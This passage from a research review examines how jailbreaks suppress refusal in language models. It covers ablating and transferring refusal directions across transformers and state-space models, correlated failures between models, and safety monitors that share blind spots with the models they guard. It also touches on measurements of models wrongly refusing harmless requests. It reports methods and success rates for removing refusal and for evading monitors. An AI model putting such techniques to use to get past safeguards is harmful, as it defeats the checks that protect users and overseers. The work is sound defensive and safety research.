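In the earlier example, restoring the component along the refusal direction to 10 moves (9, −3) to (13.2, 2.6) but leaves the sideways shift of 4. If the model now refuses, reducing that component was necessary for the attack to work; if it still complies, the sideways shift or something later in the model was enough to make it comply. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a "repair" test based on this principle, which adds back the part of a refusal-related contrast that a roleplay attack has removed.

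*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) applied such a test to attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Restoring the harm direction increased refusals by 34 percentage points more than a random vector of the same size in one model and 17 points more in another. The effect was partial, and none of the combinations of layer and strength tested, across four layers and three strengths, restored refusal selectively.

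In the same study, replacing the full activation brought refusals to 100%, but an activation from a harmless request did the same. This control shows that the intervention was disrupting the model rather than restoring its recognition of harm. The attacks studied also act on the start of the answer, not on the request, so the result may not apply to suffixes or personas.

### A test in both models at once

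To show that an attack transfers by acting on the refusal direction, researchers would have to run the repair test on the same prompts in both models. They would choose prompts that each model refuses without the attack and answers with it. They would then measure how much the attack reduces the component along each model's own refusal direction, and restore what was lost. Refusal should return in both models, and more often than after adding a random vector of the same length. Both models should also still answer harmless requests under the same treatment.

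The studies of suffixes, jailbreak vectors and probes do not show how a transferred prompt affects the refusal direction in the target model. A related experiment in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) maps a refusal direction from one model into another and finds that ablating it there makes attacks succeed more often, but this does not show how a transferred prompt affects that direction either.

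Prompts that defeat only one of the two models would be just as informative, particularly if the models were very similar. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares such models. Its main experiment used 150 models with 1 billion parameters and measured how often each model answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts instead of refusing. When two models shared a pre-training run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pre-training runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models from separate runs on different data.

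Differences in template strength and request mildness do not fully explain the differences between runs. On one set of prompts, sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation by 0.210, and by 0.525 after the researchers removed the average effects of each template and each request. The automatic judge counted many refusals as successes, but human labels on four of the models also showed more agreement within a run than between runs.

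The researchers have released the models and the results for each prompt. If the refusal direction explains which attacks transfer between two runs, a prompt that defeats only one run should either push that run much further along the direction than the other, or push both about equally far but cross only one run's threshold because the thresholds differ. If the pushes and thresholds are the same in both runs, something other than that direction must explain why the attack failed to transfer.

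## Whether different models share the same refusal representation

The claim that two models represent refusal in the same way can mean at least three things. It can mean that their refusal directions have identical coordinates, so a researcher could copy one model's direction into the other unchanged. It can mean that the directions match after a rotation of one model's activation space. Or it can mean only that some fitted map predicts one direction from the other, even if the map stretches or bends the space.

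### Copying a direction fails

Separately trained models almost certainly do not share a coordinate system. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan found that two models' refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.01 before any mapping. Two random directions would have about the same similarity, so a refusal direction copied from one model to another is no better than a random one.

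*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports a failure to transfer, measured in the models' behaviour. A masked diffusion model writes by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds, whereas most chatbots add one token at a time to the end of the text. The researchers found a direction that controls refusal in masked diffusion models, and their tests in English and Chinese suggested that the two languages share it within one model. But applying the direction in the same way to an ordinary left-to-right model had no effect. They concluded that it reflects representations specific to diffusion models.

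That conclusion is too strong for this result. As Bosco and Srinivasan point out, the researchers copied the direction without mapping one activation space to the other. The test would have failed even if the second model had the same refusal mechanism in rotated coordinates.

### Maps that can invent a match

Several teams have used a learned map to transfer safety interventions between models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, fitted a map between one layer of each model. They tested it partly by replacing a real activation with its mapped version and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, transferred refusal circuits, and Poppi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, used steering across models to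 make image generation safer. According to Bosco and Srinivasan, all three studies worked within one type of architecture or between related ones.

A learned map can create the match it is meant to detect. Let the columns of Xₛ and Xₜ be the activations of the source and target models on the same prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan's flexible map is the matrix W that minimises

‖WXₛ − Xₜ‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term discourages large entries. The solution is

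W = XₜXₛᵀ(XₛXₛᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Because Xₜ comes first in this product, W maps every vector to a weighted sum of the target's activations. If those activations differ mainly by whether the prompt is harmful, many of the sums will point largely along the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, whatever the input vector.

For example, suppose that both models represent harm in their first coordinate and topic in their second. In the source model, both coordinates are either 1 or −1. In the target model, harm is 10 or −10 and topic is 1 or −1. The best linear map multiplies the first coordinate by 10. The source direction (0.17, 0.98) is almost entirely about topic, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, (1, 0), is 0.17. The map sends it to (1.7, 0.98), whose similarity with the target's refusal direction is 0.87. A rotation would have left the similarity at 0.17.

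Bosco and Srinivasan saw this in real models. After they applied the flexible map, random directions from the source model reached cosine similarities of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction. They therefore warn against treating high similarity after mapping as evidence of a shared representation, and rely instead on a stricter map and on changes in behaviour.

### From transformers to models without attention

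Their experiments compare models that process text in very different ways. A transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. A state-space model has no attention and instead carries forward a running summary, h, which it updates at each token:

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + (ΔₜBₜ)xₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

Here x is the layer's input, y is its output, and t now counts tokens. A and D stay fixed after training, while Δ, B and C depend on the current token. The step size, Δ, controls how much each token adds to the summary.

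The transformers were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the main state-space model was Falcon-Mamba 7B. Bosco and Srinivasan also tested a second state-space model, Falcon3-Mamba 7B, as well as RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of recurrence, and Zamba2 7B, a hybrid of state-space layers and occasional attention.

They first computed the refusal direction in one model and used the flexible map to carry it into another. They ablated the mapped direction there and counted how many harmful requests drew an unsafe answer, using the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B to label the answers. As a control, they sent a random source direction through the same map and then removed its component along the target model's refusal direction.

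| Source → target | No change | Target's own direction ablated | Mapped direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
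| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The mapped direction had a large effect in every row. The researchers had removed the refusal component from the random control, so its failure to reproduce the effect shows that refusal depends on the target's refusal direction, but not that the source's direction was needed to find it. A random direction that kept its refusal component would test this. For the pair Falcon-Mamba → Mistral, such a control had made the effect look non-specific. The flexible map may therefore have produced some of the match itself.

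The rotation is a better test because it preserves angles. The table shows the results when the researchers used this rotation to map transformer directions into the other designs. For Zamba2, they tested the outputs of the state-space layers and attention layers separately.

| Target | Source | No change | Rotated direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
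| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, Llama's rotated direction worked about as well as the model's own, which raised unsafe answers to 41.5%. The answers also remained coherent.

The result for RWKV-6 is weaker because ablating a random direction also made the model answer 32.3% of the harmful requests, compared with 54.7% for the rotated direction. The gap is larger than chance would explain, but its size depends on the judge. RWKV-6 often apologized and then complied, and a simpler judge that looked only for an opening refusal counted these responses as refusals. Under that judge, the rates were 28.3% for the rotated direction and 0.7% for the random one.

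In Zamba2's attention layers, the effect was small enough that the confidence intervals for the two directions overlapped. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest this may be because only 13 of the model's 81 layers have attention, so removing the direction there could leave most of the refusal signal in place.

The rotation test has so far succeeded only with transformers as the source. When the researchers rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral and ablated it, Llama Guard scored 92.5% of the answers as unsafe, but only 3.0% of them were coherent. The researchers rightly do not count this as evidence.

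Where researchers measure a refusal direction can also affect whether it seems to transfer. In Falcon-Mamba, researchers estimated a refusal direction from each layer's output before that output joined the residual stream. Adding this direction to either the layer outputs or the residual stream cut the success rate of one type of attack to 6.0%. When they estimated the direction from the residual stream itself, the rate was 100%, because the model produced broken text that the judge scored as compliance. A failed transfer could therefore result from measuring the direction in the wrong place.

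### How strict the rotation test is

Bosco and Srinivasan overstate their case when they say that a rotation "has no freedom to synthesize a direction". A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, and for any two directions, some rotation will take one to the other. The test is strict because a single rotation has to fit many prompts at the same time.

The choice of those prompts therefore matters a great deal. The best-fitting rotation tends to line up the largest differences that the two sets of activations share. If the prompts mix harmful and harmless requests, the largest shared difference is probably the one between harmful and harmless. The rotation would then map one model's refusal direction onto the other's almost automatically, as long as each model separates the two kinds of request, even if the models arranged everything else differently.

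A rotation maps one model's refusal direction onto another's only after each coordinate has been rescaled separately. Before computing the rotation, the researchers rescaled every coordinate in both models to have the same spread. Without this step, the direction rotated from Llama had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and the one from Mistral only 0.35. Ablating these directions barely changed Falcon-Mamba's behaviour. With rescaling, the similarity was 0.998.

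Two further tests were meant to rule out the possibility that the rotation itself had created the match. In one, the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with the source's activation from one prompt and the target's from another. A harm probe carried from a transformer into Falcon-Mamba then had an AUROC of 0.33, compared with 1.00 for correctly matched pairs. But if the mismatched pairs often joined a harmful prompt to a harmless one, we would expect this failure even if the rotation had learned only which prompts were harmful. A sharper control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt, and each harmless prompt with a different harmless one. If the probe still worked, the rotation would have learned little more than whether a prompt was harmful.

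In the other test, the researchers left out one of eight request categories at a time, fitted the rotation and the probes on the remaining seven, and tested them on the one left out. The transported probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged an AUROC of 0.95, and their scores across categories had a correlation of 0.99. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the transported one 0.75.

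The transported probe is applied to the target's own activations, so if the rotation has turned it into a near copy of the target's own probe, the two probes will get similar scores on every category. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a map that had merely found the target's refusal axis would contain no information about which categories are hard for the target, but the scores would match without that information. The test usefully shows that the match holds for kinds of harm that the researchers left out of the fitting, but it cannot show how the match arose.

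The experiments show that models with and without attention both have a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and that refusal depends on that direction in both. The evidence that the surrounding geometry also matches is weaker.

### A shared idea of harm

Models may share a representation of harm rather than of refusal itself. Bosco and Srinivasan trained harm probes on five base Mamba models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters, which had been pre-trained but had not had the later training that teaches refusal. The probes took the step size, Δ, as input and reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99, while a probe limited to surface features such as wording stayed near chance. These models had apparently learned from ordinary text to represent harm.

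Codestral-Mamba 7B, a coding model with little safety training, recognized harmful requests but rarely refused them. A probe separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Yet amplifying the model's "refusal direction" didn't make it refuse, because it had hardly learned to connect that direction to a refusal. At low strengths the answers stayed the same, and at higher strengths they became incoherent.

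This fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The rotation from Llama to Falcon-Mamba may therefore have matched only a concept of harm that both models learned in pre-training. Ablating that concept would stop refusals in either model, even if the two models went from recognizing harm to refusing in quite different ways.

Researchers could test whether the shared part of the representation comes from pre-training or safety training by mapping a base model's harm direction into a chat model and ablating it there. If this reduced refusals about as much as ablating the chat model's own direction, the shared part would have to come from pre-training, because the base model had never learned to refuse. If a direction from a safety-trained model worked much better, that model and the chat model would seem to share something that safety training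 adds.

### Maps trained without refusal data

A map trained on ordinary prompts avoids the main weakness of the rotation test because its training doesn't single out harmful requests. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained such maps between seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three Llamas, three Qwens and one Gemma. This gives 42 pairs, counting each direction separately. The training prompts came from LIMA, a collection of about a thousand varied instructions.

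The MATCHA method predicts each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, so it does not assume that each layer has a single counterpart. The weights depend on the prompt, and the mixture passes through a small neural network to produce the prediction. The resulting maps mostly paired layers at similar depths, but each layer drew on a band of several layers in the other model.

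To test the maps, the researchers took prompts outside the training set, mapped each prompt's activations into the other model's space, and looked for the nearest real activations there. These belonged to the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the relative depths of the two models. A thousand ordinary prompts were therefore enough to find a good deal of common structure, though such a flexible map cannot show that the structure is the same up to a rotation.

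To test whether refusal follows the same map, Sudakov and colleagues computed a refusal direction v in the source model. While the target model processed a harmful request, they mapped its activations X into the source's space with a map A, added a multiple of v there, and mapped the result back with a second map B. The change they made to the target was

ΔX = B(A(X) + cv) − B(A(X))

A negative c suppresses refusal. Subtracting the second term cancels the error that the two maps introduce on their own, so the change is zero when c is zero. If the maps were linear, ΔX would be c times the mapped direction, but they are nonlinear, so the change can differ between prompts.

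The table shows the share of 387 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, that led to answers Llama Guard classified as unsafe. Each row is a target model, and each column is the source of the direction.

| Target | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | – | 89.5% | 88.3% | 33.8% | 49.1% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
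| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.3% | – | 81.0% | 39.9% | 37.3% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6% | 69.0% | – | 8.3% | 9.1% | 80.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.0% | 37.7% | 46.3% | – | 65.3% | 33.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 51.0% | 23.2% | 45.5% | 6.3% | – | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.7% | 23.7% | 25.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | – | 30.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17.0% | 12.5% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 26.2% | – |

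Refusal directions can transfer between models from different companies. The direction from Qwen 7B made all three Llama models answer at least 80% of the harmful requests. Transfer also works without a neural network. Command-V, an earlier method that fits a separate linear map for each layer, used the same direction to make the same three models answer between 66% and 78% of the requests.

Transfer was also very uneven. It averaged 54% within families and 39% between them, but the within-family average was 81% among the Llamas and only 26% among the Qwens. The Qwen 7B direction worked much better on the Llamas than on the smaller Qwens, which is the reverse of what we would expect if closely related models always had the most similar refusal representations.

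Some of this unevenness probably reflects how easy each model is to steer. Gemma's direction raised the rate of unsafe answers to 86.7% in Llama 1B, while Llama 1B's direction raised it to only 17.0% in Gemma. A fair comparison would divide each figure by the effect of the target model's own direction, since a model that responds weakly to its own direction will probably respond weakly to other models' directions too.

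The best strength for a direction transferred less reliably than the direction itself. For the table, the researchers used a small set of harmful requests to choose the strength, c, separately for each pair. When they instead kept the strength that worked best in the source model, the average over all pairs fell from 43% to 36%, and the figure for Qwen 7B's direction in Llama 1B fell from 90.5% to 19.0%.

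### What the steering results leave open

Sudakov and colleagues compared the transferred directions with no steering and with the model's own direction. A random direction would also have been a useful control, because strong steering of almost any kind can disrupt refusal, as the result for RWKV-6 shows. The researchers also let the steering coefficient c be positive or negative and kept whichever value produced the most unsafe answers. In six of the 42 pairs, that value added the refusal direction instead of suppressing it, and all six directions came from the two smaller Qwens. If adding a transferred refusal direction makes a model comply more, the map probably hasn't preserved the direction's meaning.

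Incoherent text may also have inflated some of the figures. The researchers excluded settings that mostly produced empty, repetitive or very short answers when selecting each model's own direction, but they do not describe such a check for the transferred directions. Bosco and Srinivasan used the same judge and found that it could score broken text as compliance, although in their main experiments it agreed with the consensus of two human raters 94.8% of the time.

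The best general map may also not be the best map for refusal. Sudakov and colleagues report that MATCHA outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, but their summary of the steering results omits an ordinary neural network they also tested. That network was much worse at reconstructing activations, yet it averaged 45% over the 42 AdvBench results, slightly above MATCHA's 43%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, MATCHA and the network each came first in 12 pairs. Capturing more of what two models share on ordinary prompts did not, on average, make refusal transfer better.

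Bosco and Srinivasan used a strict map but fitted it on harmful and harmless prompts, while Sudakov and colleagues used ordinary prompts but a very flexible map. A better test would use a rotation fitted only on ordinary prompts. If this rotation transferred refusal directions between models from different companies, and random directions mapped the same way had little effect, the evidence for a shared refusal geometry would be much stronger than it is now.

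### Shared structure in different coordinates

These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that changes to one model's activations almost never worked when copied into another, if models share structure but not coordinates. The failed copies show that the coordinates differ, while the successful maps suggest that something about harm or refusal still has a location in one model that corresponds to a location in the other.

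MATCHA translates refusal directions between separately trained models using only ordinary text. This also comes close to a test that Gupta and colleagues could not run with near copies of one model. However, they copied trained continuous prompts rather than refusal directions, and those prompts may have overfitted to the source model and could fail even after a good translation.

None of this shows that written jailbreaks transfer because models share refusal representations. Bosco and Srinivasan measured how adding a persona to a harmful request moves a model's activations. The persona moved them away from the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba (cosine similarity −0.30) and RWKV-6 (−0.49), but towards it in the residual streams of Llama (0.65) and Mistral (0.74). Part of this difference comes from where they measured, since the similarity was close to zero at the transformers' attention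 outputs. Even so, an attack will not necessarily move two models the same way along a shared refusal direction.

It remains untested whether the closeness of two models' refusal representations predicts attack transfer better than their general similarity does. One could measure that closeness by the effect of a mapped direction relative to the target's own, with the effect of a random direction subtracted from both:

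closeness = (mapped − random) / (own − random)

For Llama's rotated direction in Falcon-Mamba, the score is (44.0 − 9.0) / (41.5 − 9.0), or about 1.08. A score of 0 would mean that the mapped direction did no better than a random one.

Researchers could compute both this score, using maps fitted on ordinary prompts, and the neighbour overlap used by Angell and colleagues for many pairs of models from different families. Within each type of attack, they could then test which measure better predicts how much a prompt's success on the source model raises its chance of success on the target. If the refusal score predicted this even among pairs with equal overlap, that would be the first direct evidence linking attack transfer to a shared refusal feature. If it added nothing to the prediction, general similarity or shared behaviour would be the better explanation, even if the refusal directions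 matched closely.

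## What shared weaknesses mean for defences built on several different models

A diversity-based defence uses several different models or checks in the hope that one attack will not defeat them all. A developer can send each request to several models and answer only if none of them refuses, or use a second model to check the first model's inputs or outputs. A society can also spread its reliance over many companies' models, so that a single attack does not disrupt every hospital and bank at once. If attacks transfer between models, these defences all protect less than you would expect from the number of models.

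### How often two models fail together

Suppose that one model fails on a share p₁ of attacks and another on a share p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that defeat both:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each fail on 10% of attacks and their failures are independent (ρ = 0), both fail on 1%, so the second model stops 90% of the attacks that get past the first. If the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, and the second model stops only 45% of those that get past the first.

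A second model can add no protection even when its failures correlate only weakly with the first model's. Suppose a strict model fails on 1% of attacks and a lax one on 10%, and every attack that beats the strict model also beats the lax one. This could happen if they share a refusal direction but have different thresholds. Both models then fail together on 1% of attacks, the same rate as the strict model alone, yet ρ is only 0.30, because a correlation cannot reach 1 when the two failure rates differ. A more useful figure is the proportion of attacks that beat the stricter model which the other would have stopped, which is zero in this example.

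These averages also assume that attacks arrive at random, but an attacker can choose them. Suppose that one attack in five succeeds half the time on each model and the rest never work. Each model still fails on 10% of attacks. Even if each attack's success on one model is independent of its success on the other, both models fail on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of attacks, so their failures have a correlation of 0.44. An attacker who knows which attacks are strong will use only those and defeat both models 25% of the time. With ten such attempts, the attacker would have a 94% chance of defeating both models at least once.

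An attacker who can test prompts against both models may do even better by searching for a single prompt that defeats both. When Schaeffer and colleagues made images to attack eight vision-language models at once, the search took no more steps than it did for one model. Against such an attacker, how often the models fail together on average matters less than whether any prompt defeats every model.

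When many models are publicly available, independent weaknesses can instead help an attacker, who needs only one model to give a harmful answer. If ten models each fail on 10% of attacks independently, at least one will fail on about 65% of attacks, compared with only 10% if they always fail together. Variety among public chatbots therefore does little to stop a determined user who can try them all. It helps when the harm depends on many systems failing at once, as when instructions hidden on a popular website could hijack many companies' agents.

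### The cost in wrong refusals

Every extra check can also block harmless requests. If two checks each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they refuse about 7.4%, and if they always refuse the same requests, they refuse 5%. The ideal pair would miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests.

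A fair test of adding a second check should hold the overall rate of wrong refusals fixed. If two independent checks together can wrongly refuse only 5% of harmless requests, each can wrongly refuse only about 2.5%. The developer therefore has to make both more lenient, and each will miss more attacks than it would if used alone.

A second model chosen because it refuses often may block more harmless requests without stopping more harmful ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

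### Correlated errors on ordinary questions

Most measurements of how often models fail together come from exam-style tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

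Random guessing is too low a baseline for how often two models should give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more common than others. If 70% of mistakes on a question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two models with independent errors will still agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time when both are wrong.

Comparing different pairs of models avoids some of this problem. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a developer raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller leaderboard, they estimated that sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often. Buying from two companies may therefore add less variety than expected if both models are among the best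 available.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. Suppose both models give the right answer an average probability of 0.6 on questions with four options. By chance they would agree 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 41% of the time. If their observed agreement is 60%, their similarity is about 0.32.

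Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests the trend does not arise simply because better models have only hard, misleading questions left to get wrong. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which include nearly all chatbots.

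Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with tempting answers more directly. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. To try to predict which pairs fail more independently, they measured how much smaller the two models' answers to open-ended prompts became when compressed together rather than separately, and corrected for which characters the answers contained.

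This measure of difference in writing somewhat predicted correlated failure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, correlated failure averaged 0.167 in the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 in those that wrote least alike. It barely changed with how similar the answers were in meaning (0.141 and 0.139). A developer could therefore use ordinary text to help choose a second model. However, the link is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controls, and none of the ten tests involved jailbreaks.

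Correlated errors limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

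Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants. If 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest, and the rankings were independent, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared error accounts for only part of this, because every firm had the same job description, so an applicant who suited one badly would suit them all badly, and some firms chose the same model by chance.

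### How far this carries over to refusal

A group of models can be more useful for refusing requests than for answering exam questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a vote could not identify which one. For harmful requests, the safe answer is known in advance to be refusal, so the developer can block a request if any model refuses it. However, this rule also blocks harmless requests that any one model wrongly refuses.

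Exam errors depend mainly on knowledge and reasoning, whereas refusals depend partly on what each company wants its model to refuse. Two equally capable models could make the same mistakes in chemistry and still refuse different chemistry questions. The trend towards more similar mistakes may therefore not extend to refusals.

Some evidence suggests that current models differ in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared how 18 frontier models responded to biology prompts of increasing risk. Grok 4.20 rarely refused the benign prompts, but its refusal pattern resembled that of four Anthropic models because all five refused more often as the risk rose. DeepSeek R1 tended to refuse different prompts from that group, so its pattern was negatively correlated with theirs. Knowing only which company made each model would not have been enough to predict which pairs were alike.

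A model's refusals of plain prompts may not predict its failures under attack. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that most frontier models rarely broke the rules without an attack, and that jailbreaks greatly widened the gaps between models, though Claude models still almost never failed. Average failure rates don't show how much protection combining models would add, because two models that each fail on 10% of jailbreaks could fail on exactly the same ones or on entirely different ones.

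The prompt-injection competition described at the beginning comes closer to measuring joint failure. Judging by its transfer rates, the other models, each used as a second check, would have stopped between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.5 would have stopped all of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B. Most of the benefit of such a pair comes from the stricter model rather than from the differences between the two. The second model would probably have been less useful if competitors had been trying to beat both models with one attack.

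### Making models fail differently

Long before chatbots, research on combining classifiers established that a combination helps to the extent that its members fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this idea through work on ensembles and on redundant safety systems. They also cite Biggio, Fumera and Roli, who studied attacks on systems of several classifiers, where an attacker who exploits something that all the classifiers share can defeat the whole system with the effort needed to defeat one.

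The obvious remedy is to train models separately or on different data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives a rough measure of how much this helps for small models. The researchers took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked 99.4% as often on a second model from the same pre-training run as on the first model, 93.1% as often on a model from a new run on the same data, and 91.9% as often on one from a new run on different data.

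So a new run makes almost as much difference as new data, but neither would stop many of the strongest attacks. The ranking of attacks changed more. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on a model from a new run only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when only the order of the post-training examples had changed. The top-ranked attack changes easily when another is nearly as good.

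Differences in pre-training data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed overall. In these experiments, then, changing the data was more useful for making a model stricter than for giving it different weaknesses. The models were all small, with at most 1 billion parameters. The main comparison also gave every model the same refusal training, so the results do not show how much variety different refusal training could add.

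### Checks that share a blind spot

Safety checks can miss the same harmful requests as the model they protect, even when the checks come from different companies. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same but varying the wording from indirect to blunt. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones.

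Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Four were text classifiers, including ones from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, and three read Gemma's activations. All seven caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The best monitor missed 153 of these and the worst missed 321.

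Combining monitors hardly helped once the false-alarm rate was held constant. The best pair, with each monitor at its own setting, missed 108 of the 344 requests but also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne loosened the best single monitor to the same false-alarm rate, it missed 116. With the combined false-alarm rate held at 1%, counting a request as flagged if any of the seven monitors flagged it left 184 misses, more than the best monitor alone. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than expected by chance.

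The monitors and the model both seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard by adding the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect wording, without changing the text. This raised the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference computed from harmless requests alone worked nearly as well, so the guard was reacting to bluntness as well as to harm.

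New training data removed most of this blind spot. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests and on harmless requests with the same range of wording. The share of answered requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%, and it also improved on other collections of prompts. Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful, a common way to reduce false alarms, cancelled the improvement on the other collections because it trained the guard to discount indirect wording. The base model stayed the same, so changing the training examples was enough to change which requests the guard missed.

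Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a defence assembled from seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old and easily jailbroken model. They ran an automated attack on 100 harmful requests. It succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. A guard model alone reduced this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. Even this guard was much weaker against a second, unfamiliar type of attack, letting 19% through.

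They also tested the six other safeguards together, without the guard. The combination let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The expected figure was 47%, based on the requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. Multiplying failure rates from separate tests, or counting only the requests on which every safeguard failed, can therefore make a combined defence look better than it is.

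Tested separately, the seven safeguards wrongly refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. If they had refused independently, the total would have been 81, so their wrong refusals overlapped more than chance would predict. But the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its input, and these changes can together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

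Two safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Across requests, the failures of any two safeguards had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model. But the results of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for how easy each request was to get answered removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. Studies of joint failure between chat models would need the same control before treating a high correlation as evidence of shared internals.

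### The case for external classifiers

Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer more predictably between similar models, and concluded that strengthening a model's own refusals would not be enough. They recommend separate classifiers for three reasons. Unlike the model, a classifier does not have to balance helpfulness against harmlessness while writing an answer. It can check a finished answer, which may be easier than producing a safe one. Developers can also update it without retraining the model.

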